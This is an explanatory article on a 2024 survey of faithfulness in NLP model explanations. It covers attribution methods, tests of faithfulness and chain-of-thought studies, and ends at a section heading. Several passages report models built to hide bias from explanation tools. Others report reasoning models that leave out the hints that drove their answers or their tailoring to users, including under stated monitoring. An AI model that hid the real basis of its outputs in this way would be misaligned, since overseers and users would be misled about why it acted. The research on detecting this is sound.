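# Faithful explanations of language models: the 2024 survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch

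## What the survey covers and what it means by faithfulness

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (2024), by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, is a survey of methods for explaining why a language model gave a particular output. NLP stands for natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, including tasks such as translation, answering questions and sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. Nearly all current NLP systems are neural networks, which compute their outputs using very large sets of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. People can't read a neural network rule by rule, as they can a simple decision tree (one rule might check whether the word "advertisement" occurs more than twice), so researchers have devised many methods to explain its outputs. The survey reviews over 110 of these methods and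 assesses whether their explanations are faithful, meaning that they show how the model actually reached its output.

Qing Lyu, Marianna Apidianaki and Chris Callison-Burch wrote the survey at the University of Pennsylvania. They posted a first version under the same title, *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, on 22 September 2022. The journal *Computational Linguistics* accepted a much revised text in January 2024 and published it that June. Most of the survey's evidence therefore comes from classifiers and from models that are small by present standards. Lyu and colleagues consider it a weakness of the field that most explanation methods deal with tasks such as choosing a label or marking the stretch of a passage that answers a question, while few deal with models that write free text. The survey discusses large language models such as GPT-3 only briefly, near the end of its review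 of methods, when it covers explanations that researchers obtain by prompting. Lyu and colleagues ran no experiments. They gathered what others had reported, and often found that nobody had tested a method for faithfulness.

### What a model encodes and what it uses

"Explaining a model" can mean finding out what the model has learned or why it produced a particular output. Much early work did the former. For instance, a researcher might train a small, separate classifier on the internal activations of a translation system and find that the classifier can recover the grammatical structure of the input sentence. As Lyu and colleagues pointed out in the 2022 version of the survey, the system may hold this information without using it to translate, relying instead on some cruder cue.

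Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found experimental support for this worry. They built an artificial task in which verb tense and noun number had no bearing on the right answer, and language models still encoded both. A model can therefore encode information it doesn't use, so studying what it encodes shows only a correlation with what it does. Lyu and colleagues compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence and performance. A speaker's knowledge of a language would in theory allow a sentence with infinitely many embedded clauses, but no speaker ever produces one. The survey is about performance, meaning what causes a model to give a particular output, so a faithful explanation in its sense is a causal claim.

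### Faithfulness and plausibility

The survey bases its definition of faithfulness mainly on Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a short opinion piece that has shaped most later work on faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. It is plausible if it convinces the people who read it. Lyu and colleagues add that a plausible explanation must also be understandable to its audience, so plausibility depends on who the audience is. For example, a diagram of how relevance flows between the layers of a network may be plausible to an engineer but meaningless to a patient or a loan applicant.

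Two extreme examples show that an explanation can have one of these properties without the other. A copy of all the model's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation, because it omits and distorts nothing, but no human can make any use of it. Now suppose that someone asks readers which words they would rely on to judge a film review, then presents their answers as an account of how the model works. The readers will find the account entirely convincing because it describes their own reasoning, but it has nothing to do with the model.

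Real explanations lie somewhere in between, so a strange-looking one is hard to interpret. If a method gives its highest scores to "the" and "a" in a review, and low scores to "awesome" and "great", the method may have failed, or the model may really depend on "the" and "a" because of some accident in its training data. We cannot tell which from how plausible the explanation looks. In the second case, the odd explanation is correct, and a more sensible-looking one would have hidden a defect in the model.

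A convincing explanation that is unfaithful can do more harm than no explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation is persuasive but false, the judge may base a decision about someone's liberty on grounds that played no part in the prediction, whereas with no explanation the judge would at least know that the grounds were unknown. Developers can also make explanations misleading on purpose. The survey describes work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained a model to keep its attention weights (a common basis for explanations) low on "he" and "she" while still using those words to make predictions, so that a user who inspected the weights would have seen no sign of gender bias. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations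 rarely helped people working alongside a model to decide more accurately, and instead increased their trust in the model even when it was wrong. Their study is only indirect evidence of the danger, because it tested common explanation methods and not ones chosen for being unfaithful, but it suggests that people will not spot unfaithful explanations unaided.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg said that human judgement of an explanation's quality must not count as evidence of its faithfulness. They argued that people cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, because if they understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation. People can only judge whether it sounds right, which is plausibility. The same reasoning rules out scoring explanations against the correct answers to the task, since a faithful method has to account for a model's mistakes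 as well as its successes.

Measuring whether users perform better with an explanation does not show whether it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words were highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model reached its answer.

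Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation that a person can take in is shorter than the process it describes, so it loses information and will be wrong for some input. Researchers who look for a counterexample to a method will therefore find one, and by 2020 the literature was full of such refutations. Jacovi and Goldberg asked for a measure of degree, which would allow someone to conclude, for example, that a method is faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input but not others. Neither they nor Lyu and colleagues supplied one. Lyu and colleagues call the definition loose and note that in practice researchers define faithfulness by whatever test they use in each study.

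### Five families of method

Lyu and colleagues sort the methods into five families and illustrate them with a classifier that has labelled the text "This movie is great. I love it." as positive.

Similarity-based methods search the training data for examples that are close to this input in the model's internal representation, such as "The movie is awesome", and present them as the reason for the label. They assume that the model treats examples with similar representations in the same way. Analysis of model-internal structures examines parts of the network, such as single neurons or the attention weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on the others. If "great" and "love" have the largest weights, the analyst infers that these words decided the label.

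Backpropagation-based methods work backwards from the output through the network to give each word an importance score, which measures how much it contributed. "Great" and "love" get the highest scores if a slight change to either would have a large effect on the output. In counterfactual intervention, a researcher changes something and observes the result. For example, they might replace "great" with "OK", leave the rest of the text alone, and conclude that "great" was important if the probability of the positive label falls considerably.

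Self-explanatory models produce an explanation together with the output, without a separate explanation method. Given a film review, such a model might output "positive" and add that the words "great" and "love" show that the writer liked the film.

The first four families yield post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model's output. The fifth, self-explanatory models, includes the explanations most people now encounter, the reasons a chatbot gives when asked. It also includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Builders of self-explanatory models have often claimed that their systems are faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that this claim needs testing like any other, and Lyu and colleagues conclude that it does not hold for many of the models.

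Importance scores suit the classifier in the example because there is only one label to explain. It is much less clear how to compute them for a model that writes several paragraphs, which has no single output to trace back to the input.

### Six kinds of test

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning process directly, so every test of faithfulness has to rely on something observable instead. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind the tests of their day. Some testers assumed that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way. Some assumed that a model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs must have reasoned similarly about them. Others assumed that some parts of an input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse these assumptions. Lyu and colleagues doubt all three,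 and their verdicts on the six kinds of test follow largely from those doubts.

| Kind of test | What the tester does | Verdict in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic | Checks a method against logical requirements, for example that its explanations change when the model's weights become random | Recommended; a failure counts against a method, but a pass does not prove it faithful |
| Predictive power | Uses the explanation to predict the model's outputs on new inputs | Recommended, if the prediction comes straight from the explanation or from another model |
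| Known-answer (the survey's "white-box") | Applies the method where the true reason for the output is known in advance | Recommended, though the cases are simpler than real ones |
| Perturbation | Removes or alters the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and measures the change in output | Caution; widely used, with no complete remedy for its faults |
| Robustness | Checks that nearly identical inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations | Rejected as a measure of faithfulness |
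| Human perception | Compares the explanation with what people would rely on | Rejected; it measures plausibility |

Most of the recommended tests check conditions that a faithful explanation must meet but an unfaithful one might also meet, so Lyu and colleagues advise using more than one test. They also ask researchers to define faithfulness before testing for it and to state the test's assumptions. They are cautious about perturbation partly because removing words can produce an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training, such as a sentence with a word missing. The output may then change because the sentence no longer makes sense, even if the missing word was unimportant.

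Robustness tests check whether similar inputs get similar explanations, so they can penalize faithful ones. Suppose two pictures of a cat differ only in the length of its fur, and an image classifier labels both "cat" with about equal confidence. The classifier could have relied on the shape of the body in one picture and the shape of the ears in the other, in which case faithful explanations would differ and fail the test. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Ju and colleagues, who showed that this happens in realistic language tasks: models gave the same label to sentences of similar meaning but reached it by different reasoning. An unstable explanation may therefore mean that the explanation method is unfaithful or that the model itself is erratic, and a robustness test cannot distinguish between the two.

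Text raises a further difficulty because a tester can't change a word imperceptibly, as they can the pixels of an image. Even a synonym may have a quite different internal representation in the model from the original word. Adding a little noise to the original word's representation may produce one that matches no word in the vocabulary.

The cat argument shows that instability does not prove an explanation unfaithful. It seems that instability could still be a useful warning sign, depending on how often models switch their reasoning between nearly identical inputs, which the example does not establish. Lyu and colleagues still value stability because people find explanations easier to follow when they do not change drastically between similar cases.

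The survey does not rank any of the five families as the most faithful, and the evidence it collects would hardly support a ranking. Researchers have seldom tested similarity-based methods for faithfulness. They have tested backpropagation-based methods mainly by perturbation, and counterfactual intervention more often by predictive power and known-answer tests. Results from different tests often can't be compared, and when they can, they often conflict. The survey therefore advises users to prefer a method whose design gives some reason to expect faithfulness and whose developers have tested for it. Lyu and colleagues also want more research on the tests themselves, but it is hard to check whether a test works. A good test should score faithful explanations above unfaithful ones. Researchers can easily make unfaithful explanations by generating them at random, but to obtain explanations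 that are reliably more faithful, they would already need a way to identify them.

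## Logical requirements and cases with a known answer

Researchers can sometimes use axiomatic tests to show that an explanation is unfaithful without knowing what a faithful one would look like. For example, if a word has no effect on a model's output, an explanation that gives the word a high importance score must be wrong. Gradient methods, which belong to the backpropagation-based family, are a good case to study because their formulas are short enough to check by hand.

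### Gradients and saturation

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one part of the input changes very slightly. If F(x) is the output, such as the probability that a review is positive, and xᵢ is one feature of the input, the simple gradient method gives xᵢ the importance score

∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

Each word enters the network as a long list of numbers, called its embedding, and each number has its own gradient. The researcher has to combine a word's gradients into one score, for instance by averaging them or taking the length of the vector they form.

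The gradient shows how responsive the output is to a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributed. Suppose a model computes F = 0.1a + 2b, and the input has a = 50 and b = 1. Then a contributes 5 to the output and b only 2, yet the gradient for b is twenty times as large. Gradient times input corrects for this by using the score

xᵢ × ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

which comes to 5 for a and 2 for b.

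Both methods break down when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a minimal example, a network with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The baseline, a neutral input that stands for the absence of information, is x = 0. The output is 0 at the baseline, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Both methods give x no importance, although changing x alone from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation, and it is common in neural networks because many of their units level off when their inputs are large.

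The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, integrated gradients, takes the gradient at every point on a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and not only at the end:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying this average by the distance travelled, 2, gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

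Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a general requirement called sensitivity. If an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the model's outputs for the two differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. Integrated gradients also meets a stronger requirement called completeness, which is that the scores always add up to the difference in outputs, F(x) − F(x′).

### A clear failure and a disputed one

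Guided Backpropagation, a method first used on images, fails worse than the simple gradient. Many networks contain units that output max(0, z), so they are off when their input z is negative. In an ordinary backward pass, no signal flows through a unit that was off. Guided Backpropagation also blocks every negative signal, which yields cleaner pictures of the pixels that supposedly mattered. Nie, Zhang and Patel showed that the method mostly recovers parts of the input image. It produces much the same picture whichever class the network predicts. Even an untrained network with random weights yields a picture that people find meaningful. It is hard to see how such a picture could explain a prediction.

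A more controversial requirement, implementation invariance, is that two models with identical outputs on every possible input should get identical explanations. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on the function the network computes. Layerwise Relevance Propagation and DeepLift violate it because they pass shares of the output back from layer to layer by special rules, and the result can depend on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan and colleagues considered this a defect. Training might arrive at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and they thought it undesirable for the explanation to depend on which.

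Lyu and colleagues disagree with this requirement and give sorting as a counterexample. Many algorithms return the same sorted list but take quite different steps to produce it, so it would be odd to insist on one explanation for them all. The requirement is reasonable if an importance score only divides credit for the output among the inputs, because the internal steps are then irrelevant. But in the survey, a faithful explanation should reflect how the model reached its output, and by that standard the sorting example seems decisive. Lyu and colleagues prefer to check that an explanation changes when the model's weights are randomized, and Guided Backpropagation does poorly on this check.

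Axiomatic tests also exist for explanations in words. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith proposed that the input words that matter for a model's label should also matter for the explanation it writes. Lyu and colleagues think this is reasonable, but point out that the test uses gradient methods to find which words matter, so it assumes that those methods, another kind of explanation, are faithful.

### LIME, SHAP and models simple enough to read

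A violated requirement shows that a method is wrong in some cases, but not how often it is wrong on the models people use. To find that out, researchers need tests with known answers. The easiest way to get a known answer is to explain a model simple enough that people can see which features it used, such as a small decision tree or a logistic regression (which adds up a weighted score for each feature).

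Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on models of this sort. LIME treats the model as a black box. It makes many copies of a sentence, masks a random selection of words in each, and records the model's output on every copy. It then fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original sentence. The linear model's coefficients are the importance scores. LIME recovered 90% of the features that the transparent models relied on. This is encouraging, but LIME fits a simple model, so one would expect it to do well when the model under study is also simple. Lyu and colleagues note that a linear model cannot approximate every decision boundary even locally, for example a circular one with the input inside it.

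SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players. Here the words are the players and the model's output is the payout. Adding the words of a sentence one at a time can change the output at each step. A word's Shapley value is the average change when that word is added, taken over all possible orders. Ten words have more than 3.6 million orders, so SHAP estimates the average. Exact Shapley values come with theoretical guarantees, but Lyu and colleagues found no empirical evidence on whether these guarantees hold for the estimates.

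Logical requirements can rule out some methods, but they do not always determine a single answer, and even exact methods can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each number half the credit, because it averages over both orders of changing the numbers from baseline to input, and whichever number changes second raises the output from 0 to 1. Both sets of scores add up to the total change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave the example, conceded that preferring one method to the other is somewhat subjective.

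Researchers have also built models with a known bias that LIME and SHAP failed to reveal.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang introduced in 2017, estimate how a model's output would change if a particular training example were missing, without requiring the model to be retrained. The estimate assumes a convex loss function, which deep networks generally lack. Basu, Pope and Feizi found that the estimate's accuracy varied greatly with the network's depth and width and with the example they tested.

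### Planted shortcuts

Decision trees are very different from neural networks. Researchers can get a known answer for a neural network by planting a shortcut in its training data that the network has to use to do well.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built a case with a known answer from 12,000 beer reviews. They labeled each review positive or negative at random, so that nothing in the text could predict the label. They then changed every article in the positive reviews to "the" and every article in the negative ones to "a". A network that ignored the articles would be right about half the time. Theirs was right over 97% of the time, so it must have used them. Yet the articles, which were 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the network's attention weight, barely more than they would have received if the weight had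 been assigned at random.

The same team altered photographs of birds, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area, again after shuffling the labels. SHAP did best of the five methods they tried, but on average it placed only 69% of its importance scores inside the altered region, which covered 40% of the picture. Nearly all of the scores should have been there. The methods often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence was the reason for the prediction. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers try an explanation method on a model with a known shortcut before using it to look for unknown ones.

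Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, kept the original data and its labels but added 20% more examples, copied from the data, in which invented tokens determined the label. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In harder versions, the label depended on two tokens together or on their order. Models trained on the expanded data scored almost 100% on new texts containing the shortcut, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, which confirms that the first group had learned to use the invented tokens.

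Bastings and colleagues then checked how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top. They used three datasets and two kinds of network. One was BERT, a widely used language model from Google, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence. A score of 1 means the method ranked every planted token at the top.

| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens |
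|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient (vector length) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated gradients (placeholder token as baseline) | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME (3,000 altered copies) | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The simple gradient, which fails the sensitivity requirement, was the best method for BERT, and integrated gradients, which was designed to satisfy it, did much worse. The saturation example is still valid, but this result suggests that a flaw demonstrated in theory may matter little in a particular network, and that a method can satisfy the requirement and still fail to identify what the network relied on.

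Small choices had large effects. Averaging each token's gradients, instead of taking the length of their vector as the table does, cut the simple gradient's score on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline did no better on BERT than gradient times input. Three of the four methods passed a test with one planted token on an LSTM perfectly but did worse, sometimes far worse, with two tokens or on BERT, so that test alone would have given little warning of these problems. A method that cannot find a planted token is unlikely to find subtler influences, but one that can may still miss them.

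### Tests of the tests

Known answers can also help researchers judge the tests themselves, which often conflict. For example, in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) compare four sets of importance scores for a short film review. One test ranked LIME's scores the most faithful, and another ranked them the least faithful.

To compare tests, they defined diagnosticity, the probability that a test T prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

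D(T) = P(T ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

Chan and colleagues used random importance scores for v. They used scores from LIME, gradient methods and similar tools for u, which is harder to obtain, because these scores at least depend on the model. Two deletion tests did best. Comprehensiveness, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highest-ranked words are deleted, rated the non-random scores higher about 76% of the time. Sufficiency, which keeps only the highest-ranked words, did so about 74% of the time. A test that checks whether deleting the single top word changes the label did so only 8 to 10% of the time, mostly because the label seldom changes, so the two explanations tie.

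Beating random scores is a weak requirement. The comparison may also favour deletion tests, because LIME and one of the other tools themselves work by deleting words.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found a better source of pairs, which also works for explanations in words. They edit a model's knowledge in two different ways that lead to the same answer. For example, one edit might make Rihanna a researcher and the other might make her a lawyer. Both versions of the model should then answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second, so a good test should score it higher for the first. In most of the experiments, the edit was a new fact placed at the start of the prompt, and the researchers wrote the explanations themselves or had another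 model write them.

Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests on four tasks with two small models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first version of the paper, no test beat chance on every task with both models. One test, Filler Tokens, replaces a chain of thought with dots and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer changes. On fact-checking, it scored the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time with Qwen but only 28% with Gemma. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than chance. In the version published in November 2025, the results are somewhat more favourable. They rate Filler Tokens the best test overall, but still find that results vary with the task and the model.

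Yes-or-no tests did worst, as they had for Chan and colleagues. When Filler Tokens recorded only whether the answer changed, its score fell from 82% to below 1%. Scores this low mean that the test could not distinguish between the two explanations, not that it ranked the wrong one higher.

The method depends on the edits working as intended. As a check, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether the faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was in fact-checking, but in a task built on analogies between capital cities it was less than half the time, so the scores for that task are hard to interpret. Toker, Calderon and colleagues get a known answer differently in *LIBERTy*, which uses language models to build pairs of texts that differ in a concept such as gender or experience. Researchers can then compare the effect an explanation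 attributes to the concept with the actual effect of changing it.

A test that cannot distinguish two explanations built to differ in one decisive fact should not be trusted with harder cases. Passing is weaker evidence that a test works than failing is that it doesn't, because a real explanation may mix true and false reasons or omit the reason that mattered most. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced their prepared explanations with ones Qwen had written, the tests generally scored lower, and in two of the four tasks Qwen's explanations often omitted the edited fact.

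## Changing the input or the model and observing the effect

Planted shortcuts and edited facts provide known answers only in cases that researchers have built for the purpose. With an ordinary model and input, researchers can still test an explanation by experiment. If the explanation attributes an output to certain words or reasoning steps, changing them should change the output.

### Deleting words

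The most common experiments of this kind delete words. The two measures that did best in Chan and colleagues' comparison, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from DeYoung and colleagues (2020). Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to its original label for the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation ranks highest. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

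A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the label's probability should fall when the important words are removed. Its sufficiency score should be close to zero, because those words alone should be nearly enough to produce the label.

In an example with invented probabilities, a classifier gives "This movie is great. I love it." a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an explanation picks out "great" and "love". Without those two words the probability drops to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.40. With only those two words it is 0.90, so sufficiency is 0.05. Another explanation picks out "movie" and "it". Without them the probability is 0.93, and with only them it is 0.52, so comprehensiveness is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.43. The first explanation scores better on both measures.

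However, deleting "great" and "love" leaves "This movie is. I it.", an out-of-distribution input, so the probability may have dropped only because the text is garbled. Hooker and colleagues studied this problem by removing the supposedly important parts of images from both the training and test sets, then training a new classifier. It still achieved decent accuracy with 90% of the input gone, which suggests that some of the large drops in earlier tests occurred because the altered images were unusual. But Lyu and colleagues point out that the retrained classifier is a different model from the one being explained.

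Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. They designed a model for decisions such as loan applications that first detects whether parts of the input are missing. It uses only sensitive features such as race to decide on complete applications, and harmless features to decide on incomplete ones. LIME and SHAP work by deleting parts of the input, so their explanations make the model look unbiased even though it is biased against real applicants.

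Deleting one word at a time also misses interactions between words. In "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad", either "mediocre" or "bad" is enough to make the review negative. Deleting only one of them leaves the label unchanged, so testing single words would suggest that neither matters. Deleting groups of words solves this in principle, but a sentence of 20 words has over a million possible groups, so researchers have to search for the important ones approximately.

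Sufficiency tests can also mislead, as De Cao and colleagues illustrated with a model that answers questions by marking a phrase in a passage. If a researcher deletes everything except the right phrase, the model will mark that phrase because nothing else is left, even if it used the rest of the passage when it had the full text.

### The attention debate

In *Attention is Not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace challenged the use of attention weights as explanations, which is appealing because the model already computes the weights and they are easy to display. For trained classifiers, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the real ones but left the output almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the real weights were highest on "waste" and "asking", but substitute weights that were highest on "myself" and "was" gave the same prediction.

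Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is Not Not Explanation* (2019) that people had constructed these substitute weights and no model had learned them. Even when they trained a model specifically to learn such weights, it seldom did. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) then showed that models do learn misleading attention weights with a different training objective. Other researchers defended attention for translation, where changing the weights that connect the output to the source sentence substantially changes the translation. Bastings and Filippova (2020) concluded that researchers should identify which input words mattered using methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients or deletion, though they thought attention was still worth studying for other reasons.

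Jain and Wallace's experiment does not fully support the claim in their title. Other attention weights could have produced the same output, but the model's actual weights may still have contributed to it. The result of Pruthi and colleagues is harder to rebut because the misleading weights in their experiment are the trained model's own.

Lyu and colleagues give three reasons why attention weights mislead. By the later layers of a network, the numbers stored at the position of "great" already contain information from the surrounding words, so a high weight on that position doesn't reflect "great" alone. Analysts also often examine a single layer, commonly the last, and miss how information moved through the others. Finally, attention weights were not designed to measure a word's causal effect on the output. Tutek and Snajder partly addressed these problems by training models to keep the numbers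 at each position close to those of the original word. Altering the attention weights then had more effect on the predictions.

Researchers can also intervene on concepts that no single word expresses, such as grammatical structure. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues adjust a model's internal representations until no linear classifier can recover the concept from them, then measure how much the predictions change. A large change suggests that the model was using the concept, not just encoding it. However, the erasure may be incomplete or may destroy other information, and a language model without syntax is arguably as unnatural as a sentence with missing words. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore reverse a concept instead of erasing it. In "The man that they see ___ here", they altered the model's representation so that the blank seemed to fall inside the clause "that they see". The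 model then gave more probability to "are" relative to "is", so it was probably using the clause boundary to choose the verb.

### Models designed to explain themselves

When a model produces its own explanation, the test is whether its answer depends on that explanation. Lyu and colleagues compare three designs.

A predict-then-explain model chooses an answer and then passes it to a second component that writes a justification, so the answer can't depend on the justification. Developers usually train the second component on explanations written by people, which makes its output plausible but does nothing to make it faithful.

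In an explain-then-predict model, one component first writes an explanation or extracts a few words from the input, and another then chooses the answer from that alone. This design guarantees only that the second component uses the extracted words, not that it uses them as a reader would expect, although developers have called it "faithful by construction". If the first component extracts "not good" from a review, the second might respond to the number of words and ignore their meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg later confirmed that this kind of problem occurs.

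Written explanations can leak the answer in a similar way. Suppose a model has to decide whether "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" contradicts "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The first component generates the explanation that holding a stick means using one's hands, so the adult is not empty-handed. The second component could answer "contradiction" just because the explanation contains "not". Kumar and Talukdar tried to prevent this by generating one explanation for each possible answer and having the second component compare them all.

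In joint designs, either the component that answers sees both the input and the explanation, or a single model writes the explanation and the answer as one text. In both cases, the answer doesn't have to depend on the explanation. Ordinary chain of thought is a joint design, since the final answer doesn't have to follow from the steps before it.

Even when a model is split into named parts, the parts may not do what their names suggest. To answer whether a picture shows more donuts than bagels, a neural module network runs a module called "count" on each item and another called "compare" on the results. If developers train the whole network only on final answers, "compare" may learn to produce the answer without using the output of "count". Subramanian and colleagues found failures of this kind. Training the modules on intermediate results helped but made the final answers less accurate.

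Lyu and several colleagues proposed a stricter design, Faithful CoT, in 2023. The language model translates the question into a program, with comments in plain English, and a separate solver runs the program to get the answer. For example, if a shop has 4 boxes of 12 pens and sells 9, the model might write

pens = 4 × 12

left = pens − 9

and the solver would return 39. Anyone can check that the answer follows from the program, because the solver does nothing else. But as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge, how the model got from the question to the program remains opaque. If something improper in the prompt had influenced the model, it could write a program that led to the wrong answer, and the solver would run it faithfully. The approach also suits only questions that someone could express as a program.

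### Altering the reasoning

Researchers can measure how much a model's answer depends on an ordinary chain of thought by altering the chain. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Google's small model Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. These changes led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general-knowledge questions, and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

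Those three figures are not quite comparable because only the mathematics steps had their numbers altered, so Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations. Inserting misleading statements into the school mathematics led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while changing numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. The difficulty of the task evidently matters much more than the kind of change made to the steps. When a problem is easy for the model, the written steps have little effect on the answer, so we learn little from them about how the model reached it.

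Other researchers remove steps without replacing them. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) applies this test to 16 recent models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, between 74% and 88% of the steps were necessary on five of the six tasks, meaning that the answer changed without them. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, no more than 15% were necessary on any task. On this test, o4-mini's reasoning appears much more faithful.

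Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found a reason to doubt that conclusion. They compared step-removal scores with human labels of whether each chain was faithful. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain, the test scored the faithful one higher only about 35% of the time, which is below chance. They suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas an invented justification may be closely tied to the answer it supports. Human labels are questionable evidence of faithfulness, for the reasons Jacovi and Goldberg gave, but Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal when they determined by experiment which chains depended on a hint. A low step-removal score may therefore only mean that the model did not need to write its reasoning down.

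### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A hint test changes the question rather than the model's reasoning. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint almost certainly caused the switch, so the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions it.

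*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts the early results. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by up to 36%. In their explanations, the models argued for B in detail and never mentioned the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) ran hint tests on two models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

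Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who saw only the answer would usually not learn of the hint.

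These percentages depend heavily on how the researcher runs the test. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's experiment, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues reported for it. Three methods of scoring the same 10,276 responses produced overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A single figure such as 25% is therefore a poor guide to how faithful a model is in general.

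Hints in multiple-choice questions also differ from most of what influences a model in ordinary use. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's views, either as a summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model could infer them. This evidence was either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's files.

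Gema and colleagues checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user, which is a stricter test than looking for a mention. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the user's views, and less often when the evidence came from a tool rather than in a user message. The difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. An assistant that reads its user's email could therefore be tailoring its answers when its reasoning is least likely to say so.

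### Is an omission unfaithful?

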